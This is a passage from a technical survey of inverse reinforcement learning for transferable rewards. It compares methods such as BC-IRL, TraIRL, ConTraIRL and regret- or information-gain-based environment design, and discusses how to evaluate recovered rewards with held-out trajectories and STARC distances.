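BC-IRL evaluates a reward by the policy it produces. In each round, the algorithm improves the policy slightly under the current reward, then compares the policy's actions with the expert's in the demonstrated states. It calculates how changing the reward would have changed the policy update, and adjusts the reward so that the next policy matches the expert more closely. Because the policy explores while it learns, the reward also has to guide it usefully in states the expert never visited.

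In the main test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a point in space. The learner had 100 demonstrations with goals inside a cube 0.2 metres wide. Szot and colleagues then trained new policies on the learned rewards, with goals drawn from larger cubes.

| Width of the cube | BC-IRL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 100% | 96% |
| 0.4 m | 100% | 94% |
| 0.55 m | 76% | 34% |

In the largest cube, AIRL's original policy succeeded 38% of the time, and retraining on its reward did not improve on that. With BC-IRL, retraining raised success from 48% to 76%, though the results varied considerably across the three seeds.

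Part of AIRL's problem was that policies learned slowly from its reward. In a simpler task, a point had to move to the centre of a map, where the demonstrated routes met. Policies trained from new starting positions ended an average of 0.53 from the centre with AIRL's reward, compared with 0.04 with BC-IRL's. With three times as much training, AIRL's average distance fell to 0.08.

None of these tests changed the dynamics. BC-IRL assumes that new situations have the same physics and the same rule for success, and differ in where the robot starts or where the goal is. Its results are evidence that a reward can generalize to new states, which a transferable reward must do, but they do not show that the reward would still work on a robot with a damaged joint.

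### Abstracted states

Gui and Doshi (2025) do change the robot's body in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, and they claim transfer without target demonstrations. Their method, TraIRL, assumes that experts in different environments behave alike at the right level of abstraction. For example, ant robots with different disabled legs move their legs differently, but their torsos travel similarly.

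One encoder network compresses the states of all the source environments into a shared abstract form. A separate decoder for each source reconstructs the original states, so the abstract form must retain useful detail. A classifier learns to distinguish the experts' abstract states from those of the learning policies, and the method fits a reward to the differences the classifier finds. A new policy then learns by practice in the target environment, using the same encoder and reward.

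Gui and Doshi used 50 trajectories from two source environments with different legs disabled. The next-best method in the table was designed to cope with changed dynamics.

| Target | TraIRL | Next-best method | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah, no disability | 5,835 | 4,513 | 6,420 |
| Ant, legs 1 and 3 disabled | 2,918 | 2,585 | 3,369 |
| Ant, legs 0 and 2 disabled | 3,157 | 2,618 | 3,591 |

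Half Cheetah is a simulated running robot with two legs. TraIRL reached between 87% and 91% of the expert's return on all three targets, using a reward learned entirely from other bodies. This result is good evidence for zero-shot transfer when the goal stays the same.

Another test, with a simulated assistive robot, measured transfer from feeding a person to scratching an itch. TraIRL scored −3.8, compared with −10.1 for the next-best method and −1.2 for the expert. But Gui and Doshi gave TraIRL and the other methods a hand-set bonus for reaching the goal in the target task, so the demonstrations supplied only a way of moving towards a goal that the designer had specified.

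The guarantee for TraIRL requires the best target policy to visit the abstract states about as often as the source experts do, which nobody can check without knowing that policy. Gui and Doshi point out that the experts' abstract states lie much closer together than their original states. For one Half Cheetah source, the distance to the target is 2.83 before abstraction and 0.62 after. But the two kinds of state have different scales, so these distances are not directly comparable. Dividing each by the distance between the two sources gives ratios of 2.1 before abstraction and 1.7 after. For the other source, both ratios are 1.5, and for the two ant targets the ratio is larger after abstraction. The returns show that the reward transferred, but these distances do not establish why.

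### Separating dynamics from goals

TraIRL removes the differences between its sources, which is a mistake if the sources have different goals. Suppose a company has recordings of one robot feeding a patient with nothing in the way, and of another giving a patient a drink around an obstacle. The company now wants a robot to feed a patient around the obstacle, a combination of goal and dynamics that none of its recordings show.

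Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026), in *ConTraIRL*, use one encoder for dynamics and another for goals. During training, the dynamics encoder learns to give similar outputs to expert states with the same dynamics and different goals, provided that they come from the same phase of the task, such as standing, walking or running. The goal encoder does the reverse. The reward is

$$\hat R(s,d,g,\psi) = \Phi_d(s,d)^{\top} z_d(\psi) + \Phi_g(s,g)^{\top} z_g(\psi)$$

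Here $d$ labels the dynamics, $g$ the goal and $\psi$ the phase. $\Phi_d$ and $\Phi_g$ are the encoders, and $z_d$ and $z_g$ are the average encodings of expert states with the same label and phase. A state gets a high reward if it resembles the states experts visited under these dynamics and also those they visited while pursuing this goal.

ConTraIRL reached 93% to 97% of the expert's return on new combinations in four simulated robots, while TraIRL reached 50% to 57%. Both reached at least 96% when only the dynamics varied, so the difference comes from mixing goals. In the assistive simulator, ConTraIRL completed 62% of new combinations of goal and obstacle, compared with 31% for the best alternative and 4% for TraIRL.

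These results are few-shot, because the learner also received 20% of the states in one expert trajectory from the target. Gui and colleagues used Half Cheetah to test how much these states mattered. The table gives returns as a fraction of the expert's. SFM and PCIL are imitation methods that do not separate dynamics from goals.

| Share of target states | ConTraIRL | PCIL | SFM | TraIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
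| 20% | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

With no target states, every method failed, even though the source demonstrations contained both the goal and the dynamics. With 20% of the target states, the simpler methods came close to ConTraIRL. Separating the factors helped most between these two amounts, where the target data were useful but too sparse to be enough. The main ablations remove the separate encoders, the phase labels or the target states, but not the source demonstrations, so it remains unclear how much of the 0.95 comes from off-target data.

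ConTraIRL also requires labels for the dynamics, the goal and the phase of every state. Its reward changes with the dynamics label, so it is not a shared reward in the sense of the multi-environment likelihood. Part of the reward describes how experts behave under particular dynamics, so there is no average encoding to compare with for dynamics that no source expert faced.

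## Choosing the next environment to demonstrate in

A designer can often choose the environments in which experts demonstrate, although the methods for a shared reward have so far taken them as given. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robotics lab, which can easily change an object's mass or friction, while every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. The choice of environment can matter a great deal, as the two-room example with exchanged buttons showed.

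### Removing the ambiguity by experiment

Amin and Singh first studied the most favourable case, in which the learner can choose any dynamics. The expert is strictly optimal, her reward depends only on the state, and the learner sees what she would do in every state. Their method resembles the halving search that Amin and colleagues later used with known task rewards, but here only the dynamics change.

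The first stage is a knockout tournament to find the states with the highest and lowest rewards. The learner pairs the states and gives the expert two actions in each state, one that stays put and one that moves to the partner state. Her choice shows which state she prefers. One environment can test every pair at once, so each new environment halves the number of candidates.

In the second stage, the expert can either stay in a state $s$ forever or take a gamble. The gamble sends her permanently to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ or to the best state with probability $1-\alpha$. If the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1, she should stay when $R(s)$ is above $1-\alpha$. Suppose she gambles at $\alpha = 0.5$ but stays at $\alpha = 0.75$. Then $R(s)$ lies between 0.25 and 0.5, and the next environment uses $\alpha = 0.625$. Each state has its own $\alpha$, so one environment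 narrows the range for all of them.

With 100 states, the tournaments take at most 14 environments, and seven more determine every reward to within 0.01, except for the scale and an added constant. This fails only if the expert values all states equally, because she may then do anything, and no experiment can show that she is indifferent.

Designers can rarely send an expert from any state to any other, so Amin and Singh also consider a learner that must pick from a fixed set of environments. The learner keeps track of all the rewards that fit the behaviour so far and picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of them, whatever the expert does there. If the best plan can guarantee to rule out a certain volume with $n$ environments, this greedy rule comes within 1% of that volume with about $4.6n$.

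Amin and Singh tested an approximate version on a 10-by-10 maze in which the learner could build walls. One cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. In an open maze, the expert walks straight to the best cell, so she reveals the smaller rewards only when walls make the best cell hard to reach.

Learning from a single maze left an error of more than 5 in at least one cell, even with the best of 100 random layouts. After 25 mazes, the largest error was 0.27 with greedy selection and 0.97 with the better of two random methods. An error of 0.97 is about the size of the smaller rewards, so a learner trained on randomly chosen mazes could still mistake an empty cell for a rewarding one. In these runs, the learner was given the expert's action in all 100 cells of every maze, far more than one trajectory contains.

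### Choosing where the current estimate would do worst

Ruling out the largest volume of rewards gives equal importance to every cell, including cells that no sensible policy would visit. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments by the value at stake instead. Their learner holds a belief about the reward, which is a probability for each candidate $R$. The Bayesian regret of a policy $\pi$ in an environment with dynamics $T$ is the value it is expected to lose under that belief:

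$$\text{BR}(T,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\,G^{*}_{R,T} - G_{R,T}(\pi)\,\big]$$

$G^{*}_{R,T}$ is the return of the best policy for $R$. The next environment is the one where even the best compromise policy has a high regret:

$$T_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{T}\, \min_{\pi}\, \text{BR}(T,\pi)$$

Kleine Buening and colleagues have the learner request a demonstration in the maximin environment, where even its best policy has the highest expected regret. In each environment, the policy that minimises expected regret is the one that is optimal for the reward function averaged over the learner's current beliefs.

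Suppose the learner in the two-room example assigns equal probability to two rewards: 1 for each step in room B, or 1 for each press of the button that leads to B in the reliable rooms. The discount factor is 0.9 and the expert starts in A. In both the reliable and the slippery rooms, the same policy is best under either reward, so the regret is zero. With the buttons exchanged, the best policies for the two rewards earn 9 and 10, an average of 9.5, but no single policy averages more than 5. The regret is 4.5, so the learner exchanges the buttons for the next demonstration.

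If the regret is zero in every available environment, the average reward already gives an optimal policy in all of them, provided the belief includes the true reward. Further demonstrations could still refine the reward estimate, but they would not improve behaviour in those environments.

Design and inference alternate:

1. Sample plausible rewards, given all the demonstrations so far.
2. Find the environment with the highest regret for those samples.
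3. Record the expert there.
4. Update the belief with the multi-environment likelihood, and repeat until the budget runs out.

This version, ED-BIRL, suits small problems. For robots, Kleine Buening and colleagues use ED-AIRL, which fits a separate AIRL reward to each environment's demonstrations and treats these rewards as equally plausible. To get its best guess of the reward, ED-AIRL fits the demonstrations jointly, using one reward network $g$ for all environments and a separate shaping network $h$ for each.

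In one illustration of ED-BIRL, an expert walks to the nearest of three goals in a maze with several strips of lava. The learner could add obstacles, and it saw two trajectories in each maze. After three mazes, it had found all three goals and most of the lava. Learning from one fixed maze revealed only the nearest goal. Random obstacles also failed to reveal all three goals, and in a second version of the task, eight random mazes were still not enough. These results are from individual runs, not averages.

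The larger test used robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo and a maze with continuous positions. Kleine Buening and colleagues changed the robots' bodies or gravity and added walls to the maze to make 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 others for testing. Every method received 50 expert trajectories. For ED-AIRL and a version that chose environments at random, these came from five environments, or ten for the maze task, while ordinary AIRL and behavioural cloning received all 50 from one. The table gives returns in the test environments with standard errors, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

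| Task | ED-AIRL | Random selection | AIRL, one environment | Cloning, one environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 | 22 ± 0 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 | −6 ± 1 |
| Half Cheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 | −14 ± 1 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 | 130 ± 1 |

Averaged over the four tasks, learning from demonstrations in several random environments scored 14 points higher than learning from one environment, and choosing the environments by regret added another 6. The chosen environments did better than the random ones in the maze and Swimmer and slightly worse in the other two tasks, but none of these differences is large compared with its standard error. The experiment is therefore good evidence for demonstrating in varied environments, but weak evidence for choosing them by regret. In Swimmer, the expert's original actions worked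 so well under changed dynamics that copying them did better than optimizing any of the learned rewards.

ED-AIRL also takes a lot of compute, because the number of policies it must train grows with the square of the number of rounds. Five rounds took between half a day and a full day on one machine.

Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues, in *AMBER* (2024), use entropy as the criterion and generate environments in which the expert's behaviour is hard to predict. They report that their algorithm finds informative environments efficiently and improves reward learning. The criterion is sensible because a learner gains little from watching behaviour it could have predicted. But the unpredictability has to come from the learner's uncertainty about the reward. In the drifting rooms, where actions have no effect, the expert acts at random regardless of what she wants, so watching her gives the learner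 no information about the reward.

### Curvature as information about the reward

Villin and colleagues wanted a rule with a guarantee on how the loss falls as demonstrations accumulate. They assume a soft-optimal expert, a reward that is linear in known features and a finite list of available environments. They measure what a demonstration can contribute by the curvature of the loss, which is high where a change in the weights changes the expert's behaviour a lot. In environment $P$ the curvature is a matrix:

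$$\mathcal{H}_P(\theta) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A(\tau)\,A(\tau)^{\top}\big]$$

Here $\lambda$ is the temperature, and $A(\tau)$ is a sum over the actions in the trajectory $\tau$. Each term is the feature totals expected after the action minus those expected on average in that state. If the expert's choices never affect a feature, as with the sailor's wind, that feature's entry in $A$ is always zero.

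In the two-room example, let $R$ be the reward for each step in B, and $b$ the reward for pressing the button that leads to B in the reliable rooms. The temperature is 1, and the true values are $R = 1$ and $b = 0$.

| Environment | Log-odds of pressing that button |
|---|---|
| Reliable rooms | $0.9R + b$ |
| Slippery rooms | $0.54R + b$ |
| Buttons exchanged | $-0.9R + b$ |

Each environment reveals one combination of the two weights. Suppose the learner has 100 choices from the reliable rooms and 100 from the slippery ones. The two combinations are so similar that the standard error of $R$ is still 0.84. Another 100 choices from either environment would only reduce it to 0.72–0.74, while 100 choices with the buttons swapped would reduce it to 0.16.

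Villin and colleagues capture this difference with the information gain. It compares the information from a new demonstration with the information already collected, in the direction $v$ of weight space where the ratio is largest:

$$g(P) = \max_{v}\; \frac{v^{\top}\mathcal{H}_P\, v}{v^{\top}\mathcal{H}_{\text{so far}}\, v}$$

In the example, one more choice has a gain of 0.01 in the reliable or slippery rooms and 0.38 with the buttons exchanged. The full procedure is:

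1. For the warm-up, record the expert in each available environment in turn, a rule known as round-robin, and fit one reward to all the recordings.
2. Compute the curvature of every environment at the current estimate of the reward.
3. Record the expert in the environment with the largest information gain.
4. Refit the reward and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The warm-up is there because the curvature depends on the unknown reward. A choice that the expert makes with probability $p$ gives information proportional to $p(1-p)$. In the reliable rooms, this product is 0.21 if $R$ is 1, but about 0.0001 if $R$ is 10, because the expert then almost never presses the other button. A learner with a poor estimate of $R$ could therefore badly misjudge which environment is informative.

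When the program fits the reward, it also discards any part of the expert's average feature counts that lies in directions about which the environment gives no information, since that part contains only sampling noise. Computing the curvature needs only the soft-optimal policy that the fitting step has already found for each environment, while choosing by regret requires solving for many more policies.

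### What more demonstrations can and cannot fix

Villin and colleagues prove a bound for any target environment $P$, whether or not it is on the list. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

$$\text{suboptimality}(P) \;\lesssim\; \frac{d_{\star}\, d_U}{N} \;+\; g_{\perp}(P)\,B^2$$

The loss here includes the bonus for randomness. $N$ is the total number of trajectories, and $d_U$ is the number of independent directions in weight space that the available environments together reveal. The effective dimension $d_{\star}$ equals $\lambda d_U$ when the dynamics are deterministic and can be larger when they are random. $B$ limits the size of the weights, and $g_{\perp}(P)$ is the target's largest curvature along directions that no available environment reveals.

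The first part is sampling error, which roughly halves when the number of trajectories doubles and does not depend on the length of the list of environments. Adding 90 redundant environments would lengthen the warm-up but leave the rate unchanged. With round-robin selection, the proven rate can worsen in proportion to the length of the list, because the learner keeps returning to environments where more demonstrations add little information.

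The second part is a bias that does not depend on $N$. If only the reliable rooms are available, demonstrations determine only the sum $0.9R + b$. Even with unlimited data, a learner that starts from zero weights converges to $R \approx 0.45$ and $b \approx 0.50$, which fits the expert perfectly in those rooms. When the buttons are exchanged, this reward predicts that she will press the original button with probability 0.52, but the true probability is 0.29.

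Off-target demonstrations can therefore reduce the bias only if their environment reveals a direction that is not already on the list. As with the rank conditions, a designer who knows the target's dynamics can check the list before recording any demonstrations. If the list covers every direction that matters in the target, the bias is zero.

### Tests on random problems and mazes

Villin and colleagues first used random problems with 20 states and five actions. The learner could choose from ten environments and recorded 100 trajectories of 100 steps each. In one set of problems, all ten environments revealed the same directions. Every method then did about equally well, including those that only imitate the expert, so choosing the environment gave no advantage.

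In two other sets, the environments differed. Villin and colleagues tried to make the environments in the "uniform" sets differ by equal amounts, while in the "uneven" sets some differed much more than others. The table gives 100 times the largest loss over 1,000 environments that the learner had never seen. RIME is an imitation method that trains one policy to cope with varied dynamics.

| Method | Uniform | Uneven |
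|---|---|---|
| Information gain, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Information gain after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Regret (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| RIME | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behavioural cloning | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL | 26.62 | 96.06 |

In the uniform sets, the information-gain rule selected the environments about equally often, so it could hardly do better than round-robin. In the uneven sets, it concentrated on the environments whose rewards transferred well to the others and on the most isolated one. Its loss there was 36% lower than round-robin's and 24% lower than the regret rule's.

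The uniform sets were less varied than their description suggests. The search that built them aimed for a second principal angle of 45° between environments, but the average was about 2°. We can therefore infer little from them about how the rule would do when all the environments are very different from one another.

The second test used 100 mazes on a 7-by-7 grid, with rewards for waiting at any of three goals. Without a warm-up, choosing mazes by information gain took 20 trajectories to reach the loss that round-robin reached after 100, one per maze. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 trajectories. Choosing by information gain also helped with only five or 20 mazes.

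About a third of the mazes were unsolvable because walls cut off every goal, yet the rule often chose them. In a solvable maze, the expert walks to a goal and waits there, so her trajectory provides little information about most other cells. A soft-optimal expert who cannot reach a goal but has room to move wanders at random. She would linger at a reachable cell if it carried a reward, so her wandering shows that all the reachable cells have the same reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues regard unsolvable mazes as uninformative, which is true if the walls leave the expert no room to move.

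Using unsolvable mazes this way depends heavily on the model of the expert. A person who sees that every goal is out of reach might stop, and the learner would then infer that she likes the cell where she stopped. All the experts in these tests were programs that followed the assumed model exactly.

Sometimes the expert is available for only one session, so the designer has to choose all the environments beforehand. Villin and colleagues tried this by computing the information gains as if the reward were zero. The resulting losses were close to those of step-by-step selection on the random problems but higher than those of round-robin in the mazes, so planning in advance is not a safe substitute for step-by-step selection.

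### What the guarantee requires

The bound applies only once the warm-up has gathered enough information in every direction that the list can reveal. How long this takes depends on the true reward, so the designer cannot compute it. Villin and colleagues derive a looser condition that she can compute, but with their experimental settings it contains a factor of about $e^{202{,}000}$. Even under the most favourable assumptions about the reward, the bound would apply only after more than ten million trajectories with those settings. The experiments used 100, so their results support the selection rule but do not test the bound.

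Villin and colleagues spent a third of the budget on the warm-up. On the uneven sets, this raised the loss in the available environments by about 15% compared with no warm-up, and using round-robin throughout roughly tripled the loss. They suggest that the selection rule works from the start because it first picks environments that reveal directions not yet covered. A short warm-up protects against a bad first estimate and adds little loss, but there is no evidence from these tests that it improves the result.

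The method also requires a table of states, known dynamics and a reward that is linear in known features. It must solve for a policy in every available environment each time it updates the reward, which takes a lot of computation when there are many environments. Villin and colleagues propose extending the method to neural networks by treating the last hidden layer as the features, but they have not tested this.

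Finally, the learner must know the expert's temperature. The loss from assuming the wrong one grows with the square of the relative error, so a small error adds little loss. If the expert is slightly wrong about the goal, the bound gains a third term, proportional to the value she loses under the true reward. Like the bias, this term stays the same however many demonstrations she gives.

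## Testing the recovered reward

The guarantees for choosing environments assume that the learner has the right model of the expert, but a designer can't be sure that it does. In a simulation with programmed experts, she knows the true reward and can compute suboptimality. With human experts, she can only check how well the recovered reward predicts their behaviour and what a robot does when it follows that reward.

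### The test procedure

1. Set aside some target trajectories that no method may use for fitting.
2. From the rest, draw sets of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 trajectories, each containing the one before.
3. On each set, run target-only, pooled and multi-task inference, with the same off-target data for the last two. Their fits to the empty set are the zero-shot results.
4. Score every recovered reward and plot the scores against the number of target trajectories.
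5. Discard any policy that a method trained during fitting. Train a new one from random starting parameters on each recovered reward, first in the target environment and then in a rearranged copy of it.
6. Repeat everything with new random seeds and new draws of trajectories, and report the mean, the spread and the best run.

All methods need to be tested with the same target trajectories because a single trajectory can be misleading, as when an expert whose reward favors silver happens to choose gold. The strength of any penalty must be tuned on the related tasks, since tuning it on the held-out trajectories would make multi-task inference look better than it is.

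The rearranged copy should keep the expert's goal and change the route to it, as Xu and colleagues did by moving the objects on MandRIL's maps. If the reward is a table of cells, the designer can move walls or change the dynamics but not move the gold, because that would make the table wrong.

| Pattern in the results | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Pooling stays poor while target-only inference improves | The experts' rewards differ |
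| Multi-task inference fails with no target trajectories and succeeds with one or two, as on the grid | The other tasks supply a useful prior but do not determine the target's reward |
| Multi-task inference falls behind as target trajectories accumulate | The penalty is too strong for that much data |
| Target-only inference does as well as the rest from the start | The target's own demonstrations are enough |
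| Every method levels off well short of the expert | A missing feature or a wrong model of the expert |
| Good results in the target, poor ones in the rearranged copy | Memorised routes, or ambiguity that the demonstrations cannot remove |
| Good best run, poor mean | Unstable fitting or training |

These are starting points for investigation, since two causes can produce the same curve. For example, a plateau in a new environment could also be caused by bias from parts of the reward that no available environment reveals.

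### Held-out trajectories

Without the true reward, the simplest score is the log-likelihood that the learner maximises during fitting, computed on trajectories it has not seen.

With only three target trajectories, a designer can fit the reward to two, score how well it predicts the third, and repeat until each has been held out once. She should compare the methods on each trajectory separately, because some trajectories are hard for every method to predict. Gleave and Habryka did not need this test, because they knew the true rewards.

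Random guessing, a useful baseline, scores −0.69 in the simplified gold and silver tasks, where each trajectory is one choice. For the expert who wants silver, the true reward averages −0.58, and the zero-shot reward, which ranks gold first, averages −0.84. A score below random guessing suggests that the off-target data misled the learner. The expected gap between −0.84 and −0.69 exceeds two standard errors only after about nine held-out choices, so a test on one or two would provide little evidence.

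Held-out trajectories from the same environment test only the predicted policy, and many different rewards can produce the same policy. In the original two rooms, the true and shaped rewards would score equally no matter how much data was used. In the rewired rooms, the true reward scores 0.47 nats higher per choice on average, so ten choices typically favour it by about 110 to 1. If the experts share a reward across environments with different dynamics, holding out a whole environment is therefore a better test than holding out a few trajectories from each.

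### Why a new policy is needed

A policy's success is weak evidence about the reward it was trained alongside. When Gleave and Habryka tested AIRL on the symmetric mountain car, the policies trained alongside the rewards did well even in cases where most new policies trained on the same rewards failed.

A plausible explanation is that the policy behaves much like the expert late in AIRL's training, so the reward network is corrected only in the states that policy visits. A new policy begins with random actions and spends its early training in other states, where the reward may not guide it usefully.

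Reporting only the best of five runs, as in Gleave and Habryka's chart, can hide such failures. If each new policy has a 20% chance of success, at least one of five succeeds 67% of the time, so a reader would usually see a success even though four policies in five fail.

A run can also fail because of the training algorithm. To tell whether the algorithm or the recovered reward caused the failure, the designer can compare the total recovered reward of the failed policy with that of the original one. If the failed policy earns more, the recovered reward favours the failure, and more training will not help. If it earns less, a better policy exists under that reward and training did not find it, so longer training or more exploration is worth trying.

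### Reward distances

When the true reward is available, a designer can compare it directly with the recovered one, but the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers is unsuitable for this. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that this distance is sensitive to both scale and potential shaping. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 moves it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. A tiny reward and its negative are close together, yet they rank policies in opposite order.

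Joar Skalse and others designed a family of better distances in *STARC* (2023). The version that Skalse and Abate use has three steps:

1. Consider all the rewards that differ from the given one by potential shaping, or by moving reward between an action's possible next states without changing its expected reward. Choose the one with the smallest Euclidean norm.
2. Divide it by its norm, so that it has length 1.
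3. Do the same for the other reward, and halve the Euclidean distance between the results.

The distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 when they rank them in opposite order. It also bounds the worst-case regret from above and below, so choosing between policies using the wrong reward puts little true value at risk if and only if the distance is small.

STARC ignores scale, so it cannot detect when a learner ranks policies correctly but misjudges how strong the expert's preferences are. It also covers every policy, including those nobody would use. Two rewards with the same best policy can therefore be far apart because they score bad policies differently, even though this difference does not harm a robot that only follows the best policy.

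EPIC, an older distance that Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2021, does not use the dynamics. It removes shaping by averaging each reward over a fixed distribution of states and actions, then measures how well the results correlate. The table compares the true and shaped rewards of the two-room example, using a uniform distribution for EPIC.

| | Original rooms | Rewired rooms |
|---|---|---|
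| STARC distance | 0 | 1 |
| EPIC distance | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Suboptimality of the shaped reward, starting in A | 0 | 1 |

STARC is correct in both cases, but its distance changes from the smallest possible to the largest when the buttons are rewired, because the shaped reward gives a bonus for pressing them. EPIC gives the same distance in both cases. It removes shaping that depends on the next state, but not a bonus for pressing a button regardless of where the button leads, so its distance is large even in the original rooms, where the two rewards are interchangeable.

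Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that changing the discount factor can cause the same problem as changing the dynamics. Changing only the starting states is safe, because rewards that rank policies identically from one set of starting states do so from any other. A designer should therefore compute STARC separately for each environment where she plans to use the reward.

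When the true reward is unknown, the designer can still use STARC to compute the distance, under the target's dynamics, between rewards recovered with different seeds or from different halves of the data. A large distance means that the data does not determine how to rank policies in the target.

### Wrong assumptions about the expert

A recovered reward can predict held-out trajectories well and agree across seeds even when the model of the expert is wrong, because every fit then makes the same mistake. Skalse and Abate (2022) ask which mistakes are harmless if the learner has unlimited data. The Boltzmann model in the table is close to the soft-optimal one, but its action probabilities depend on values that assume all future actions are strictly optimal.

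| Model that the learner assumes | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies | Errors that preserve the best policies |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | A wrong temperature | Any, if the expert still chooses the best actions most often |
| Soft-optimal (maximum causal entropy) | A wrong temperature | No simple description |

A wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics can change the best policies under all three models. Skalse and Abate showed in 2024 that, however small the error, the learned reward is at a STARC distance of at least 0.5 from the true reward for at least one true reward. In 2022, they had presumed that slightly wrong values would lead to similar policies, but left the question open.

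For example, suppose an expert with a discount factor of 0.90 gains 90 for each step that ends in room B and loses 100 for each step that begins there. Since $0.90 \times 100 = 90$, the amounts cancel, so she is indifferent between the rooms and acts at random. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 also concludes that she is indifferent. But under the true reward, an agent with a discount factor of 0.91 would have a net loss of 1 for each step ending in B, so it would prefer room A.

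Small errors in the estimated policy can be just as damaging. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards can produce almost identical behaviour and still be almost the maximum STARC distance apart. This happens when the expert's choices barely affect what she cares about, as in the drifting rooms where she chose an action with probability 0.498 or 0.502.

These are worst cases over nearly all possible rewards. The discount example needs two large amounts that almost cancel, and building the reward from a short list of sensible features may rule that out. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards could avoid some of their negative results, if the true reward satisfies the restriction. The practical check is to refit the reward with several plausible discount factors and dynamics and see whether the best policy in the target environment changes.

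A wrong temperature is less serious. If the expert's temperature is $\lambda_E$ and the learner assumes $\lambda$, the fitted reward is the true one multiplied by $\lambda/\lambda_E$. Villin and colleagues bound the resulting loss by

$$\left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda_E} - 1\right)^2 C$$

where $C$ depends on how strongly the true reward affects behaviour. If the ratio is 1.1, the loss is at most 1% of $C$, and if it is 1.5, at most 25%. The loss here includes the bonus for randomness, because an agent with a rescaled reward acts too consistently or too erratically.

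### Skill mistaken for preference

Rescaling the reward doesn't change the best policy, but it matters when the learner compares experts or adds the recovered reward to another one. Suppose each trajectory is a single choice among silver, gold and dirt, and two experts share rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for them. The skilled expert has a temperature of 0.5 and the novice has a temperature of 2, but the learner assumes a temperature of 1 for both.

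| | Chooses silver | Chooses gold | Chooses dirt | Inferred reward for silver | Inferred reward for gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled expert | 87% | 12% | 2% | 4 | 2 |
| Novice | 51% | 31% | 19% | 1 | 0.5 |

The learner infers that the skilled expert likes both metals four times as much as the novice does, although their preferences are identical. Under a hierarchical prior, this error would count as evidence that preferences vary widely, so the learner would share less information between tasks.

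Now the designer adds a known cost for fetching silver. At a cost of 0.75, silver is still better under the true reward, by 1.25 to 1. The reward inferred from the novice gives 0.25 for silver and 0.5 for gold, so the agent fetches gold and loses 0.25. At a cost of 1.5, gold is better, but an agent using the reward inferred from the skilled expert fetches silver and loses 0.5.

The designer could suspect this mistake from the table, because a difference in temperature multiplies every weight by the same factor, here 4, whereas a difference in taste would usually change some weights more than others. To check, she can fit one shared reward with a separate temperature for each expert and compare its held-out likelihood with that of two separate rewards. If the shared reward predicts as well, a difference in skill is the simpler explanation. She still can't rule out that the novice is equally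 skilled but cares a quarter as much about everything, because a less skilled novice with the shared reward would behave identically.

The designer can estimate the expert's temperature from a task with a known reward. For example, if one option is worth 1 more than another and the expert chooses it 88% of the time, her temperature is about 0.5. The designer can then use that value for the tasks with unknown rewards, assuming the expert is equally skilled at them.

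Novices also make systematic mistakes. A novice who doesn't know about a shortcut always takes the long road, and no choice of temperature can account for this. The learner will infer that she likes the long road. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to learn both the reward and the model of the expert from one set of data. The designer needs outside information, which could come from asking the novice whether she knew about the shortcut.

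### Choosing among rewards that still fit

Even with the right model, several rewards may fit the demonstrations and recommend different policies in the target. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods into three groups. Most take any reward that fits, which works if it is the right one. A second group chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case loss across the rewards that fit, and a third chooses the policy with the smallest average loss across them.

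Suppose the learner has seen the expert only in the original two rooms, the target is the rewired pair, and the true and shaped rewards are the only candidates left. The agent starts in A.

| Rule | What the agent does | Loss if the true reward is right | Loss if the shaped reward is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the true reward | Goes to B and stays | 0 | 3 |
| Take the shaped reward | Stays in A | 1 | 0 |
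| Smallest worst loss | Goes to B with probability 1/4, otherwise stays in A | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Smallest average loss | Stays in A | 1 | 0 |

Both of the more careful rules usually or always keep the agent in the wrong room. They use the available information reasonably, but they can't supply the missing fact about what the expert wants.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, argue for the smallest worst loss when nobody can say how likely each reward is. They call that loss the uninformativeness of the data for the application:

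$$I = \min_{\pi} \max_{r} \big[\, G(\pi^{*}_{r}) - G_{r}(\pi) \,\big]$$

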